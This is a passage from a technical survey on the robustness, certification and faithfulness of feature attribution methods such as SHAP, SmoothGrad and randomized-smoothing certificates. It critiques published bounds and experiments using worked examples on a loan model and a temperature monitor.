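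The theorem's weak point is $\beta$, the failure rate on inputs with features set to zero. According to Khan and colleagues, $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when inputs containing exact zeros are vanishingly rare in the data. The bank that approves everyone is a counterexample, because its output never changes within the data and $\alpha=0$ for any $L$, however small. If incomes are spread evenly between 50,000 and 70,000 dollars, about 2.6 per cent of the pairs within 1,000 dollars of each other lie on opposite sides of 60,000. Their SHAP values differ by 0.71 in length, so astuteness cannot exceed 97.4 per cent. Adding a handful of applicants with no tenure, to cover such inputs, would barely change either number. If zeros are rare, $\alpha$ gives almost no information about the inputs SHAP relies on, so the theorem is useful only if someone also tests the model's smoothness on those inputs.

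Similar bounds exist for graph neural networks, which make predictions from data such as molecules or social networks. In *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021), Chirag Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju derive upper bounds on how far nine explanation methods can violate stability, faithfulness and fairness preservation, and compare these bounds with measurements on nine real datasets. Their derivations use Lipschitz continuity, the total variation distance and inequalities from information theory. According to Lin and colleagues, the robustness results include Lipschitz bounds for GraphLIME, an adaptation of LIME to graphs, and GraphMASK, which learns which connections are unnecessary for a prediction.

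### Judging the method and not the network

If unstable explanations can come from an unstable model, a low score does not show that the explanation method is at fault. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to separate the method's instability from the model's by comparing only inputs that the network scores alike. Two images count as similar if they are close together and the network's output for the predicted class, before conversion to a probability, differs by at most $\delta$. Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average Euclidean distance between the explanations of such images. To find similar images, they train a separate image generator on about 1,500 copies of each original.

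OSR was computed for a well-trained and a badly trained network on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the two networks had accuracies of 83.9 and 56.9 per cent. OSR ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both networks. An older metric, which compares an image with nearby training images of the same class, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained CIFAR-10 network and fourth on the badly trained one.

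A metric that isolates the method should produce a constant ranking, but the ranking could also be constant simply because OSR does not adjust for the scale of the scores. Halving every score halves a method's OSR, so methods with small scores can look robust on any network.

A network can also produce the same output from two inputs while using different features. The readings $(1.005,\,1.000)$ and $(1.000,\,1.005)$ give the monitoring system the same output, but the gradient moves from one sensor to the other. OSR would penalise the raw gradient even though it correctly reflects the change in which sensor the network uses.

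The similarity condition is also loose in practice. The examples shown use $\delta=5$, and for a two-class model a difference of 5 in the log-odds changes the odds by a factor of about 148. The generator's training formula, as printed, reverses the definition by penalising images whose output has fallen by less than $\delta$ and not those whose output has fallen by $\delta$ or more.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, take in more kinds of change. Their Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) converts the average change $\Delta$ in an explanation into a score between 0 and 1:

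$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

Separate versions of the index measure the effect of input noise, duplicated features, further training, shifts in the data and the passage of time. For perturbations of length at most $\epsilon$, they prove that

$$\mathrm{ERI} \ge \frac{1}{1 + L_E L_f\,\epsilon},$$

where $L_f$ is the model's local Lipschitz constant and $L_E$ that of the explanation as a function of the model's output.

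$L_E$ rests on the very strong assumption that an explanation depends only on the output, so any two inputs with the same output must have the same explanation. The monitoring system's raw gradient violates this, as the two readings above show, and so do most useful attributions. As with the relative metrics, insensitive explainers can score highly on the index. Sengupta and colleagues point out that an explainer that always returns the same scores reaches the maximum of 1. In their test of usefulness, a linear model trained on the top features chosen by this explainer had an $R^2$ of practically zero. Features chosen by gradient times input gave an $R^2$ of 0.87, although that method scored only 0.21 for stability over time.

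Some of the reported numbers may be unreliable. The table of average changes lists −0.2885 for SHAP, which is impossible for an average of non-negative distances. The random baseline also changes less over time than Integrated Gradients and SHAP on all three datasets in that table, so even random attributions can score well on this version of the index.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, keep the input and the model fixed and measure only whether a ranking stays the same across repeated runs. They run a method 50 times and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. The separation between two features is 0 if their distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is $k$-stable if its top $k$ features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold. For two Gaussian distributions with equal spread,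 the separation is 0.55 when the means are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 when they are two apart.

On random forests for four tabular datasets, SHAP generally had higher $k$-stability than LIME. On two of the datasets, SHAP's scores barely changed between runs, and the separation was 1. But two features can have perfectly repeatable scores that are almost tied. In the softplus version of the monitoring system with $\beta=1$, the raw gradient gives the same two scores in every run, so the features count as fully separated, even though a step of 0.01 reverses their order.

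## Certificates computed for individual explanations

A Lipschitz theorem gives one constant for all inputs, set by the steepest part of the model. A certificate is a bound that a program computes for a single input, without needing a gradient bound for the whole model. It usually concerns something a user can see in the explanation, such as which features rank highest. If the program uses random samples, the certificate comes with a confidence level, such as 99.9 per cent.

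A simple certificate for the raw gradient of a ReLU network is the distance from the input to the nearest kink. The loan applicant with four years in the job is one year from the kink, so the raw gradient stays the same for every change of length below 1. For an applicant with 3.01 years, the certified radius is 0.01. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, describe an earlier method that computes such radii for ReLU networks. To get certificates for any classifier, they used randomized smoothing, which only requires running the explanation method on noisy copies of the input.

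### Guaranteed overlap between the top features

Suppose an explanation method $h$ gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1, and let $\bar h_i(x)$ be the average score of pixel $i$ over Gaussian noise with scale $\sigma$. If $\bar h_i(x) = p$ and the input moves by at most $\rho$ to $y$, then

$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \rho/\sigma\bigr) \;\le\; \bar h_i(y) \;\le\; \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \rho/\sigma\bigr).$$

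The average falls fastest when the pixel scores 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, and the input moves straight towards the boundary. The left-hand side is the average in that case, and no property of the network appears in the formula.

For two pixels with averages $p$ and $q$, the worst case is that one falls as far as possible while the other rises as far as possible. Their order therefore survives if

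$$\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q) \ge 2\rho/\sigma.$$

With averages of 0.9 and 0.5, the order is safe up to $\rho = 0.64\sigma$.

Levine and colleagues use this comparison to guarantee how many of the $K$ highest-scoring pixels stay in the top $K$. If the pixel ranked $i$ is certain to stay above the one ranked $2K-i$, then at least $i$ of the original top $K$ remain. If fewer than $i$ remained, at least $K-i+1$ new pixels would have entered the top $K$. Only $K-i-1$ pixels outside the original top $K$ ranked better than $2K-i$, so at least one new pixel must have started at rank $2K-i$ or lower. The original top $i$ pixels all stay above that pixel, so they must also be in the top $K$, which contradicts the assumption that fewer than $i$ remained.

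In an example with $K=3$, the average scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20, and the radius is $\sigma/4$. Lowering the second score by the full $2\rho/\sigma = 0.5$ on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale gives 0.78, which is still above the fourth score, so at least two of the top three pixels remain. The printed rule can never certify all three, because for $i=K$ it compares a pixel with itself. The same counting argument works with rank $2K-i+1$, and the third score, lowered to 0.51, is then above the fourth. On images $K$ is in the tens of thousands, so a difference of one rank doesn't matter in practice.

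A program has to estimate the averages from $q$ noisy copies. To cover all $n$ scores at once with confidence $P$, Levine and colleagues allow for an error of

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(2n/(1-P)\bigr)}{2q}}$$

in each. For a 224 by 224 colour image, 95 per cent confidence and the 50 copies that Smilkov and colleagues recommend, $c$ is 0.395. Two pixels would then need averages at least 0.79 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, $c$ falls to 0.031.

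Even with that many copies, SmoothGrad's certificates were vacuous. Levine and colleagues had scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1 by dividing each gradient's absolute value by the largest. Their solution, Sparsified SmoothGrad, sets the highest-scoring fraction of pixels in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's average is then the share of copies in which it ranks near the top. They also tried keeping the scores and clipping only the top 1 per cent to 1, which worked almost as well. This suggests that a few extreme pixels had made all the other scores too similar.

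The sparsified version gave useful overlap guarantees for ImageNet images, but only for very small changes. The reported results use the top 20 per cent of pixels and a radius of 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That radius allows a change of one step on the 0 to 255 scale in at most 58 of the image's 150,528 values. Anani and colleagues note that later work tightened the bound with tools from differential privacy and extended it to other ways of measuring the change.

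### A label for every pixel

An overlap guarantee of 80 per cent leaves open which pixels make up the other 20 per cent. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately. They treat the explanation as a segmentation of the image, in which every pixel is "important" if it ranks in the top $K$ per cent and "unimportant" otherwise. The procedure runs the explanation method on noisy copies and labels a pixel only if it gets the same label with probability above a threshold $\tau$. Otherwise it abstains. For every labelled pixel, the certified radius is

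$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

This follows from the bound on $\bar h_i$, because a probability of $\tau$ cannot fall below one half within that distance. With the default settings $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is $0.15\times0.674 = 0.10$.

The temperature monitoring system provides an example of the certificate. Its raw gradient gives all the credit to the sensor with the higher reading. Let the readings be $(1.20,\,1.00)$, with $\sigma=0.1$ and $K=50$, so that one sensor counts as important. The first sensor has the higher reading in a noisy copy with probability $\Phi(0.2/0.141) = 0.921$. Suppose this happens in 92 of 100 copies. If the true probability were only 0.75, a count this high would occur about once in 80,000 attempts, so the first sensor gets the label "important" with a radius of 0.067.

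The distance to the nearest input where the order changes is $0.2/\sqrt2 = 0.141$, about twice the certified radius. Inserting the true probability of 0.921 into the formula gives exactly 0.141, so the gap comes from the fixed threshold. At the readings $(1.005,\,1.000)$, each sensor ranks first in about half of the copies, and the procedure abstains. Abstaining is correct because lowering the first reading by 0.01 reverses the order.

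For a single pixel, 99.9 per cent confidence at $\tau=0.75$ requires agreement in at least 89 of 100 copies. Dividing the permitted error by the number of pixels extends this confidence to all 50,176 pixels of an image jointly, but raises the requirement to 96.

The theorem that Anani and colleagues quote from work on segmentation is slightly too strong. It states that a labelled pixel keeps the label the procedure gives it everywhere within the radius. Only the majority label is guaranteed to stay the same, because the probability only has to stay above one half, while the procedure abstains below $\tau$. For example, at the readings $(1.10,\,1.00)$ the first sensor's probability is 0.76, which is enough for a label if the probabilities are known exactly. A step of 0.06 towards equal readings is within the radius of 0.067 but lowers the probability to 0.54, so the procedure abstains. A pixel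 labelled important can therefore lose its label within the radius, but it cannot become unimportant. Summary scores that count labelled pixels can change within the radius too.

### How much of an image the method certifies

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on 100 ImageNet images and five networks: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Two of the methods did not run on the transformer. The tests used 100 noisy copies of each image and radii of 0.10, 0.17 and 0.22. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these radii allow a change of one step in about 650, 1,900 and 3,100 of the image's values. Ghorbani and colleagues' random noise moved every value by 8 steps, which gives it a length of 12.2, more than 50 times the largest radius.

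The share of pixels that received a label depended mainly on the attribution method and the layer where it measured importance. For scores on the input pixels, RISE did best, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The raw gradient, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input had almost no certified pixels on ResNet-18. Nearly all methods did better when they scored the coarse grid of the network's final spatial layer and enlarged the result to the size of the image. Larger radii require more noise, which led to more abstentions for most methods.

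A high share of certified pixels can be uninformative. At the final layer of the convolutional networks, the raw gradient had among the highest shares because it produced an almost constant grid pattern. Anani and colleagues arranged four images of different classes in a grid and checked whether the certified important pixels lay in the image of the right class. The raw gradient at the final layer did no better than chance on this test.

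The share also depends on $K$. If a method assigns random scores and $K=5$, every pixel lands in the bottom 95 per cent in about 95 per cent of the noisy copies. With enough copies, the procedure certifies the entire image as unimportant, so this useless method reaches a share of 100 per cent. With $K=50$, the procedure would abstain on every pixel. Comparing methods at $K=50$ is therefore more informative, as is counting only the pixels certified as important.

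A stricter threshold requires more copies. Anani and colleagues report that at $\tau=0.95$ the share fell to zero for every method. No pixel can be certified at this threshold with 100 copies, because a pixel with a true probability of 0.95 would have all 100 agree with probability $0.95^{100}=0.006$, which is above the permitted error of 0.001. Certifying one pixel takes at least 135 copies, and a correction for all pixels raises this to 346.

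Certification takes 100 runs of the attribution method per image, one on each copy. This is modest for the raw gradient, which needs one forward and one backward pass per copy. RISE, the most robust method at the input layer, needs far more computation because it evaluates the network on 6,000 randomly masked versions of each copy, or 600,000 evaluations per certified map. Anani and colleagues limited the study to 100 images because of the computation required.

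### Training a network to have a certifiable gradient

An alternative to smoothing, which leaves the network unchanged, is to train the network so that its raw gradient is provably stable. Levine and colleagues observed that adversarial training for robust predictions did not produce robust explanations, so the training objective has to include the explanation.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, do this to stop networks from relying on shortcuts, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray image. Each training example comes with a mask $m$ that is 1 for features the network should ignore and 0 for the others. An earlier method, "right for the right reasons", adds the squared length of the masked gradient, $\|m\odot\nabla f(x)\|_2^2$, to the loss, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Ghitu and colleagues replace the gradient at $x$ with the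 longest one in a neighbourhood:

$$\text{loss} = \ell\bigl(f(x),\,\text{label}\bigr) + \lambda \max_{\|\xi\|\le\epsilon} \bigl\|m\odot\nabla f(x + m\odot\xi)\bigr\|_2.$$

Suppose the bank wants its model to ignore job tenure. For the applicant with four years of tenure, the derivative with respect to tenure is zero, so the earlier method imposes no penalty, even though tenure adds 0.3 to the score. With $\epsilon=1.5$, the neighbourhood extends down to 2.5 years, where the derivative is 0.1, so the new penalty is positive.

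Finding the exact maximum is intractable for large networks. One variant by Ghitu and colleagues tries random points and another searches for the maximum as an attacker would, but both can miss it. A third computes an upper bound with interval arithmetic. It starts with a range for each feature and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. The derivative of a ReLU unit is 0 if its input range is entirely negative, 1 if entirely positive, and somewhere between 0 and 1 if the range includes zero. A backward pass combines these ranges into lower and upper limits $\eta^L$ and $\eta^U$ for each derivative. For the applicant above, the limits for tenure are 0 and 0.1, which are exact. This takes at most four times as long as an ordinary forward and backward pass.

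In deeper networks the limits can become very loose, because interval arithmetic does not account for units that cannot be active together. For example, $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$ equals $x$, so its slope is 1. Around $x=0$, however, interval arithmetic treats each unit as active or inactive independently of the other, so it puts the slope between 0 and 2. Each further layer of this kind doubles the upper limit, so the limit grows as fast as the product of the layers' weight norms.

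The penalty as printed does not bound the objective. It measures how far the derivatives in the neighbourhood can differ from those at $x$, so it is zero for a linear model, even one that relies entirely on the forbidden feature. A valid bound would use the larger of $|\eta^L|$ and $|\eta^U|$ for each feature. If that bound keeps the masked gradient shorter than $\delta$ throughout the neighbourhood, moving the masked features a distance $\epsilon$ changes the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$. Ghitu and colleagues state a looser limit, with an extra term for curvature. They assume that a bound on the gradient also bounds the Hessian, which is false for a function with small, rapid ripples. The limit of $\delta\epsilon$ doesn't need that assumption.

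The table gives the percentage accuracy on the worst-performing group of test examples. In the two decoy datasets, each image has an added patch that reveals the label in training but not in testing. In ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images. The plant dataset has distracting backgrounds.

| Penalty during training | Decoy digits | Decoy skin images | ISIC | Plants |
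|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Gradient at the input | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| SmoothGrad at the input | 85.3 | 70.8 | 64.6 | 61.9 |
| Worst of random points | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| Worst point found by attack | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| Certified upper bound | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

The certified bound did best on three of the four datasets. On ISIC, the random points did better on average, but results varied too much between runs to separate the two. Replacing the raw gradient with SmoothGrad in the earlier method made little difference to worst-group accuracy, so a more robust explanation method did not substitute for a bound over the neighbourhood.

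Ghitu and colleagues also measured the average gap between $\eta^L$ and $\eta^U$ for the masked features. Certified training reduced it from 497 to 0.93 on the decoy digits and from 6,742 to 1.3 on the decoy skin images. The gradient itself changed less than these reductions suggest, because the interval limits are probably very loose for the ordinary networks and certified training favors networks with tight limits. On ISIC, the gap rose from 0.42 to 0.90.

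The certificate also does not cover the features the network is supposed to use. On the decoy digits, the gap for those features was 39.4 after certified training and 7.7 with the earlier gradient penalty. A user can therefore be confident that the patch stays unimportant, but the scores within the digit may still change a great deal.

In this case, a network's depth matters more than its number of weights. The network for the plant images has about 178 million weights, nearly all in one layer, but only seven layers. Accuracy under certified training dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues changed the number of layers. For ResNet-18 and the language model BERT, they used only the random and attack variants, which improve results but do not provide certificates.

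### Selections that survive added features

Xue and colleagues' incremental stability with radius $r$, which Jin and colleagues call hard stability, requires the prediction from the selected features to survive the addition of up to $r$ others. To prove this without checking every combination, Xue and colleagues smooth the model by dropping features at random. Their method, multiplicative smoothing, keeps each feature with probability $\lambda$, sets the others to zero and averages the class probabilities. An added feature can affect the average only when the random draw keeps it, so it changes each class probability by at most $\lambda$. If the top two classes have averaged probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the gap between them shrinks by at most $2\lambda$ per added feature, and the certified radius is

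$$r = \frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}.$$

Xue and colleagues replace the independent random draws with a structured set of masks that preserves the bound. They can then compute the average exactly from far fewer than $2^n$ masks, which makes the certificate deterministic. But the radius cannot exceed $1/(2\lambda)$, which is 2 features for $\lambda=0.25$ and 4 for $\lambda=0.125$. At $\lambda=0.25$, about 12 of 49 selected image patches remain visible to the model on average.

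The loan decision illustrates both drawbacks. "Income and years in the job" is a stable selection for the applicant. With independent draws and $\lambda=0.75$, the smoothed model approves the selection with probability 0.75 and the complete application with probability 0.61. The applicant is still approved, but the certified radius is $0.5/1.5=0.33$, which is less than one feature. A certificate for one feature requires $\lambda$ of 0.5 or less. But at $\lambda=0.5$, the smoothed model approves the complete application with probability 0.375, so it refuses an applicant whom the original model accepts.

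Jin and colleagues avoid the smoothed model by asking a weaker question. Their soft stability is the share of all additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate this share, which they call the stability rate, as follows:

- Choose how many features to add, from 0 to $r$, giving each number a probability proportional to how many sets of that size exist.
- Choose that many unselected features at random and add them to the selection.
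- Run the model, and record whether the prediction is the same as before.
- Repeat this $N$ times and report the share of unchanged predictions.

Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that $N \ge \ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ runs give an estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with confidence $1-\delta$. Jin and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to 0.1, which takes 150 runs however many features the input has. They use the same 150 runs for their version of hard stability. If the prediction doesn't change in any of them, at most 1.5 per cent of the additions would change it, with 90 per cent confidence.

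Hard and soft stability differ most when one feature is decisive. Suppose an explanation selects 49 of 196 patches, and adding one particular patch always changes the prediction. The hard stability radius is then 0, but the stability rate at $r=1$ is 99.3 per cent, because 147 of the 148 possible additions (counting the empty one) leave the prediction unchanged. At $r=10$ the rate is still about 93 per cent. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates are statistical and do not protect against an adversary.

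The stability rate can also rise with the radius, which is odd for a measure of robustness. If an explanation selects only the applicant's income, adding nothing or adding the years in the job preserves the approval, but adding the debt reverses it. The rate at $r=1$ is therefore two thirds. At $r=2$, adding both features is also allowed and preserves the approval, so the rate is three quarters. Jin and colleagues mention an alternative that computes a separate rate for each number of added features and reports the lowest, which would avoid this.

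The experiments used 2,000 ImageNet images with ViT, ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, and 10,653 short texts with the language model RoBERTa. Each explanation selected the top quarter of the features. Sampling gave informative guarantees at radii where multiplicative smoothing certified nothing. On images, selections by LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those by gradient-based methods, and all did better than random selection. On RoBERTa, the differences between methods were less clear. In one example, LIME's selection was enough for ViT to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three patches changed the prediction to "coral reef".

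Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often raised the stability rate with a modest loss of accuracy, particularly for the ResNets. Jin and colleagues explain this by writing the model's output as a sum of effects, each of which appears only when all the features in some set are present. Smoothing multiplies the effect of a set of $k$ features by $\lambda^k$, so at $\lambda=0.5$ a three-way interaction shrinks to an eighth of its size. They prove that if the original model's stability rate is at least $1-Q/\gamma$, the smoothed model's is at least $1-\lambda Q/\gamma$, where $Q$ adds up the relevant effects and $\gamma$ is the distance to the decision boundary. However, the theorem uses the same $\gamma$ for both models, while smoothing can move the output closer to the boundary or across it, as in the loan example.

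### Stable selections that change with the input

Hard and soft stability hold the input fixed, so they do not limit how much the selection changes when the input does. Suppose the monitoring system raises an alarm when its output is 0.9 or more, and the explanation selects the sensor with the larger raw gradient. At the readings $(1.005,\,1.000)$ it selects the first sensor. That reading alone triggers the alarm, and adding the second reading leaves the alarm on, so the selection is hard stable with the largest possible radius. Lowering the first reading by 0.01, to $(0.995,\,1.000)$, makes the explanation select the second sensor instead, and that selection is just as stable.

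A stricter test would not help. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. "Income and years in the job" is not such a set, because an applicant with the same income and tenure but a debt of 30,000 dollars would score 0.3 and be refused. Either temperature sensor alone is such a set, because one reading above 0.9 triggers the alarm whatever the other reading is, but Anani and colleagues' method would abstain on both sensors at these readings.

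An explanation can also pass the input test and fail the other test. If a method selects "income" for every loan applicant, its explanation never changes with the input, but the selection is unstable for the applicant with a debt of 10,000 dollars.

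## Robustness against faithfulness

An explanation that gives every loan applicant the same three scores is perfectly robust, but it contains no information about the model. Its Lipschitz constant is zero, and a program would certify its ranking at any radius. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) raise this as an objection to making explanations less sensitive. They measure sensitivity by the largest change in the explanation within a given distance of the input, which is zero for a constant explanation.

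They therefore pair it with a measure of faithfulness called infidelity, which tests how well the scores predict the model's output after a random change $I$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(I\cdot\phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

If the applicant who owes 10,000 dollars pays off the debt, the loan score rises by 0.2. The raw gradient predicts this exactly. An explanation that is always zero predicts no change, so its squared error is 0.04.

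The most faithful explanation depends on which changes $I$ the test uses. Yeh and colleagues show that the raw gradient is most faithful for tiny steps in one feature at a time, while Shapley values are most faithful when random sets of features are removed with suitable probabilities. For Gaussian steps of scale $\sigma$, setting the derivative of the infidelity to zero gives the covariance formula from Agarwal and colleagues' Theorem 1. For a continuous model, the most faithful explanation is then SmoothGrad with noise scale $\sigma$, so the best explanation changes with the step size.

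### A ripple that smoothing removes

SmoothGrad is perfectly faithful to the smoothed model $\mathbb{E}[f(x+\sigma z)]$, whose gradient it is when $f$ is continuous, so the dispute is about whether that model is the one that needs explaining. Take a model with one feature:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(20x).$$

The output stays within 0.1 of a straight line, but the raw gradient, $1 + 2\cos(20x)$, runs from −1 to 3. Averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies a cosine of frequency $\omega$ by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, which gives

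$$\text{SmoothGrad}(x) = 1 + 2e^{-200\sigma^2}\cos(20x).$$

The last three columns of the table give the root mean square error of each explanation's predicted change in output for Gaussian steps of three sizes from $x=0$.

| Explanation | Range of scores | Steepest slope | Error, steps of 0.01 | Error, steps of 0.1 | Error, steps of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | −1 to 3 | 40 | 0.0005 | 0.185 | 0.406 |
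| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 | 0.73 to 1.27 | 5.4 | 0.017 | 0.065 | 0.089 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | almost exactly 1 | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.143 | 0.212 |

The raw gradient is more than 30 times as accurate as either version of SmoothGrad for steps of 0.01, but worse than the explanation that is always zero for steps of 0.1 or 0.2. As $\sigma$ grows, the steepest slope falls much faster than the $1/\sigma$ in the Lipschitz bound, which must hold for every model with the same gradient bound.

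*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes the reason SmoothGrad removes noise as currently unknown. For a single ripple, the formula supplies a reason, which is that averaging suppresses rapid oscillations far more than slow ones, but this also suppresses any rapid oscillations that matter.

Suppose $x$ is an applicant's income in units of 100,000 dollars, and the bank approves scores of 0.5 or more. An applicant who earns 42,000 dollars scores 0.505 and gets the loan, but one who earns 52,000 dollars scores 0.437 and does not. SmoothGrad with a noise scale of 20,000 dollars gives income an attribution of 1.00 for both, which suggests that more income always helps. The raw gradient at 47,000 dollars is −1.00, which correctly shows that the score is falling there. An auditor checking whether a higher income can lose someone a loan needs to see the ripple that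 SmoothGrad averages out.

The ripple is real, but it is noise for someone who asks a broader question. If applicants report their incomes only to the nearest 50,000 dollars, nobody can tell where on the ripple a given applicant lies. If the ripple is an accident of training that would look different in the next version of the model, it does not show how income relates to repayment.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) attribute grainy explanations of image networks to the sharp transitions in ReLU networks, which sometimes rely on individual pixels. They also measure the "explanation gap" that results because smoother explanations describe a substitute for the network. A grainy explanation can therefore accurately describe a network that responds to single pixels.

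### When robustness costs faithfulness

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model's explanations are robust without further changes. For other models, they show that combining the model with a kernel, as Gaussian smoothing does, makes the explanations strictly more robust. However, an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove this for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network.

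For the raw gradient to be stable, a "robust model" must have low curvature, since a small Lipschitz constant is not enough. If the ripple above had a height of 0.001 instead of 0.1, the raw gradient would stay between 0.98 and 1.02, and smoothing would barely change it.

Yeh and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that there need not be a trade-off. They smoothed several explanation methods and measured both sensitivity and infidelity. For the raw gradient on MNIST's handwritten digits, smoothing reduced sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. They report improvements on both measures for every method and dataset, although a few printed values are unchanged to two decimals. They prove that smoothing helps when the model's response to $I$ varies much less across the neighbourhood than the explanation's prediction of that response.

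In the ripple model, smoothing with $\sigma=0.1$ cuts the error for steps of 0.1 from 0.185 to 0.065, and further smoothing raises it slightly. For steps of 0.01, both amounts of smoothing make the explanation much less faithful. Smoothing improves faithfulness until $\sigma$ is about the size of the step the user cares about, and harms it beyond that. If faithfulness is defined as closeness to the raw gradient, smoothing cannot improve it, because the raw gradient has no error by definition.

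Lower infidelity also may not help people much. Yeh and colleagues trained two classifiers on pictures with captions. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. They asked 16 people to tell from explanations which part a classifier used. SmoothGrad had lower infidelity than the raw gradient, at 0.38 against 0.55, but people did about as well as guessing with either, at 50 per cent correct with SmoothGrad and 47 per cent with the raw gradient. They were right 88 per cent of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity for removing one half of the picture, which was the change the question was about.

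Most users never choose this trade-off. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) points out that existing methods build it in, and proposes optimising explanations for a balance that the user selects. In SmoothGrad, the balance depends on $\sigma$, which is often left at a software default. *SAM: The Sensitivity of Attribution Methods to Hyperparameters* (2020) found that many attribution methods are highly sensitive to such settings, and that average accuracy scores over a dataset do not reveal this sensitivity. In the ripple example, the score at zero is 3.00, 1.27 or 1.00 depending on $\sigma$, so a SmoothGrad score is hard to interpret without knowing $\sigma$.

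### Smoothing and retraining

If the ripple arises by chance in training, smoothing should make the explanations of retrained models more similar. Suppose each training run produces $x + 0.1\sin(20x+\theta)$ with a random shift $\theta$. The raw gradients of two such models at the same input typically differ by 2. SmoothGrad with $\sigma=0.1$ reduces this typical difference to 0.27.

Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, study this effect in neural networks. Their stability error measures how much further an explanation can lie from the average over all training sets when one training example changes. They bound this error for raw gradients and show that SmoothGrad multiplies the bound by a factor proportional to

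$$\sigma^{-1/(\beta c+1)}.$$

Here $\beta$ limits how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change, and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. The improvement by a factor of $1/\sigma$ described in the paper's introduction holds only when $\beta c$ is close to zero. With $\beta c = 1$, doubling the noise reduces the bound by 29 per cent instead of 50. For very small $\sigma$ the factor exceeds 1, so the theorem shows no benefit from smoothing.

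They also show that the expected distance between SmoothGrad and the raw gradient is at most $\Lambda\sigma\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of features and $\Lambda$ depends on the norms of the network's weights. This bound grows with $\sigma$, but the distance itself may not, and for a linear model the distance is always zero.

The bound requires units with limited curvature, so it cannot hold for ReLU networks. Just to the right of zero, the raw gradient of $|x|$ is 1 and SmoothGrad is almost 0, so the distance between them is nearly 1 however small $\sigma$ is. The layer norms of the two-layer network that computes $|x|$ give $\Lambda = 2.83$, so at $\sigma = 0.01$ the bound would be only 0.028.

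For the main experiment, Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images. They compared the two networks' explanations of the same test images, with and without noise of 15 per cent of the pixel range. They measured the overlap between each network's 500 highest-scoring pixels, dividing the number of pixels in both sets by the number in either. They also measured structural similarity, which rates how alike two images look and is 1 for identical images. The explanation methods included Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using a late layer of the network, and its variant Grad-CAM++.

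| Method | Overlap, unsmoothed | Overlap, smoothed | Similarity, unsmoothed | Similarity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.061 | 0.122 | 0.163 | 0.227 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.085 | 0.163 | 0.270 | 0.326 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.110 | 0.158 | 0.872 | 0.846 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.127 | 0.221 | 0.874 | 0.886 |

Smoothing doubled the overlap for the raw gradient to 0.122, but the two networks still shared only about 109 of their top 500 pixels. Without smoothing they shared about 57, and two random sets of pixels would share about 5. For Grad-CAM, smoothing increased the overlap but slightly reduced the similarity. Ye and Farnia explain that it occasionally changed one network's map greatly without changing the other's. They also compared networks with different training recipes and architectures. Overlap rose in all twelve comparisons, but similarity fell or stayed the same in two.

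These results concern stability under retraining, not under changes to the input. Ye and Farnia state that this stability does not imply robustness to adversarial perturbations. Like Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, they recommend less smoothing for debugging a model and more smoothing for learning about the data.

### Why complete attributions can fail

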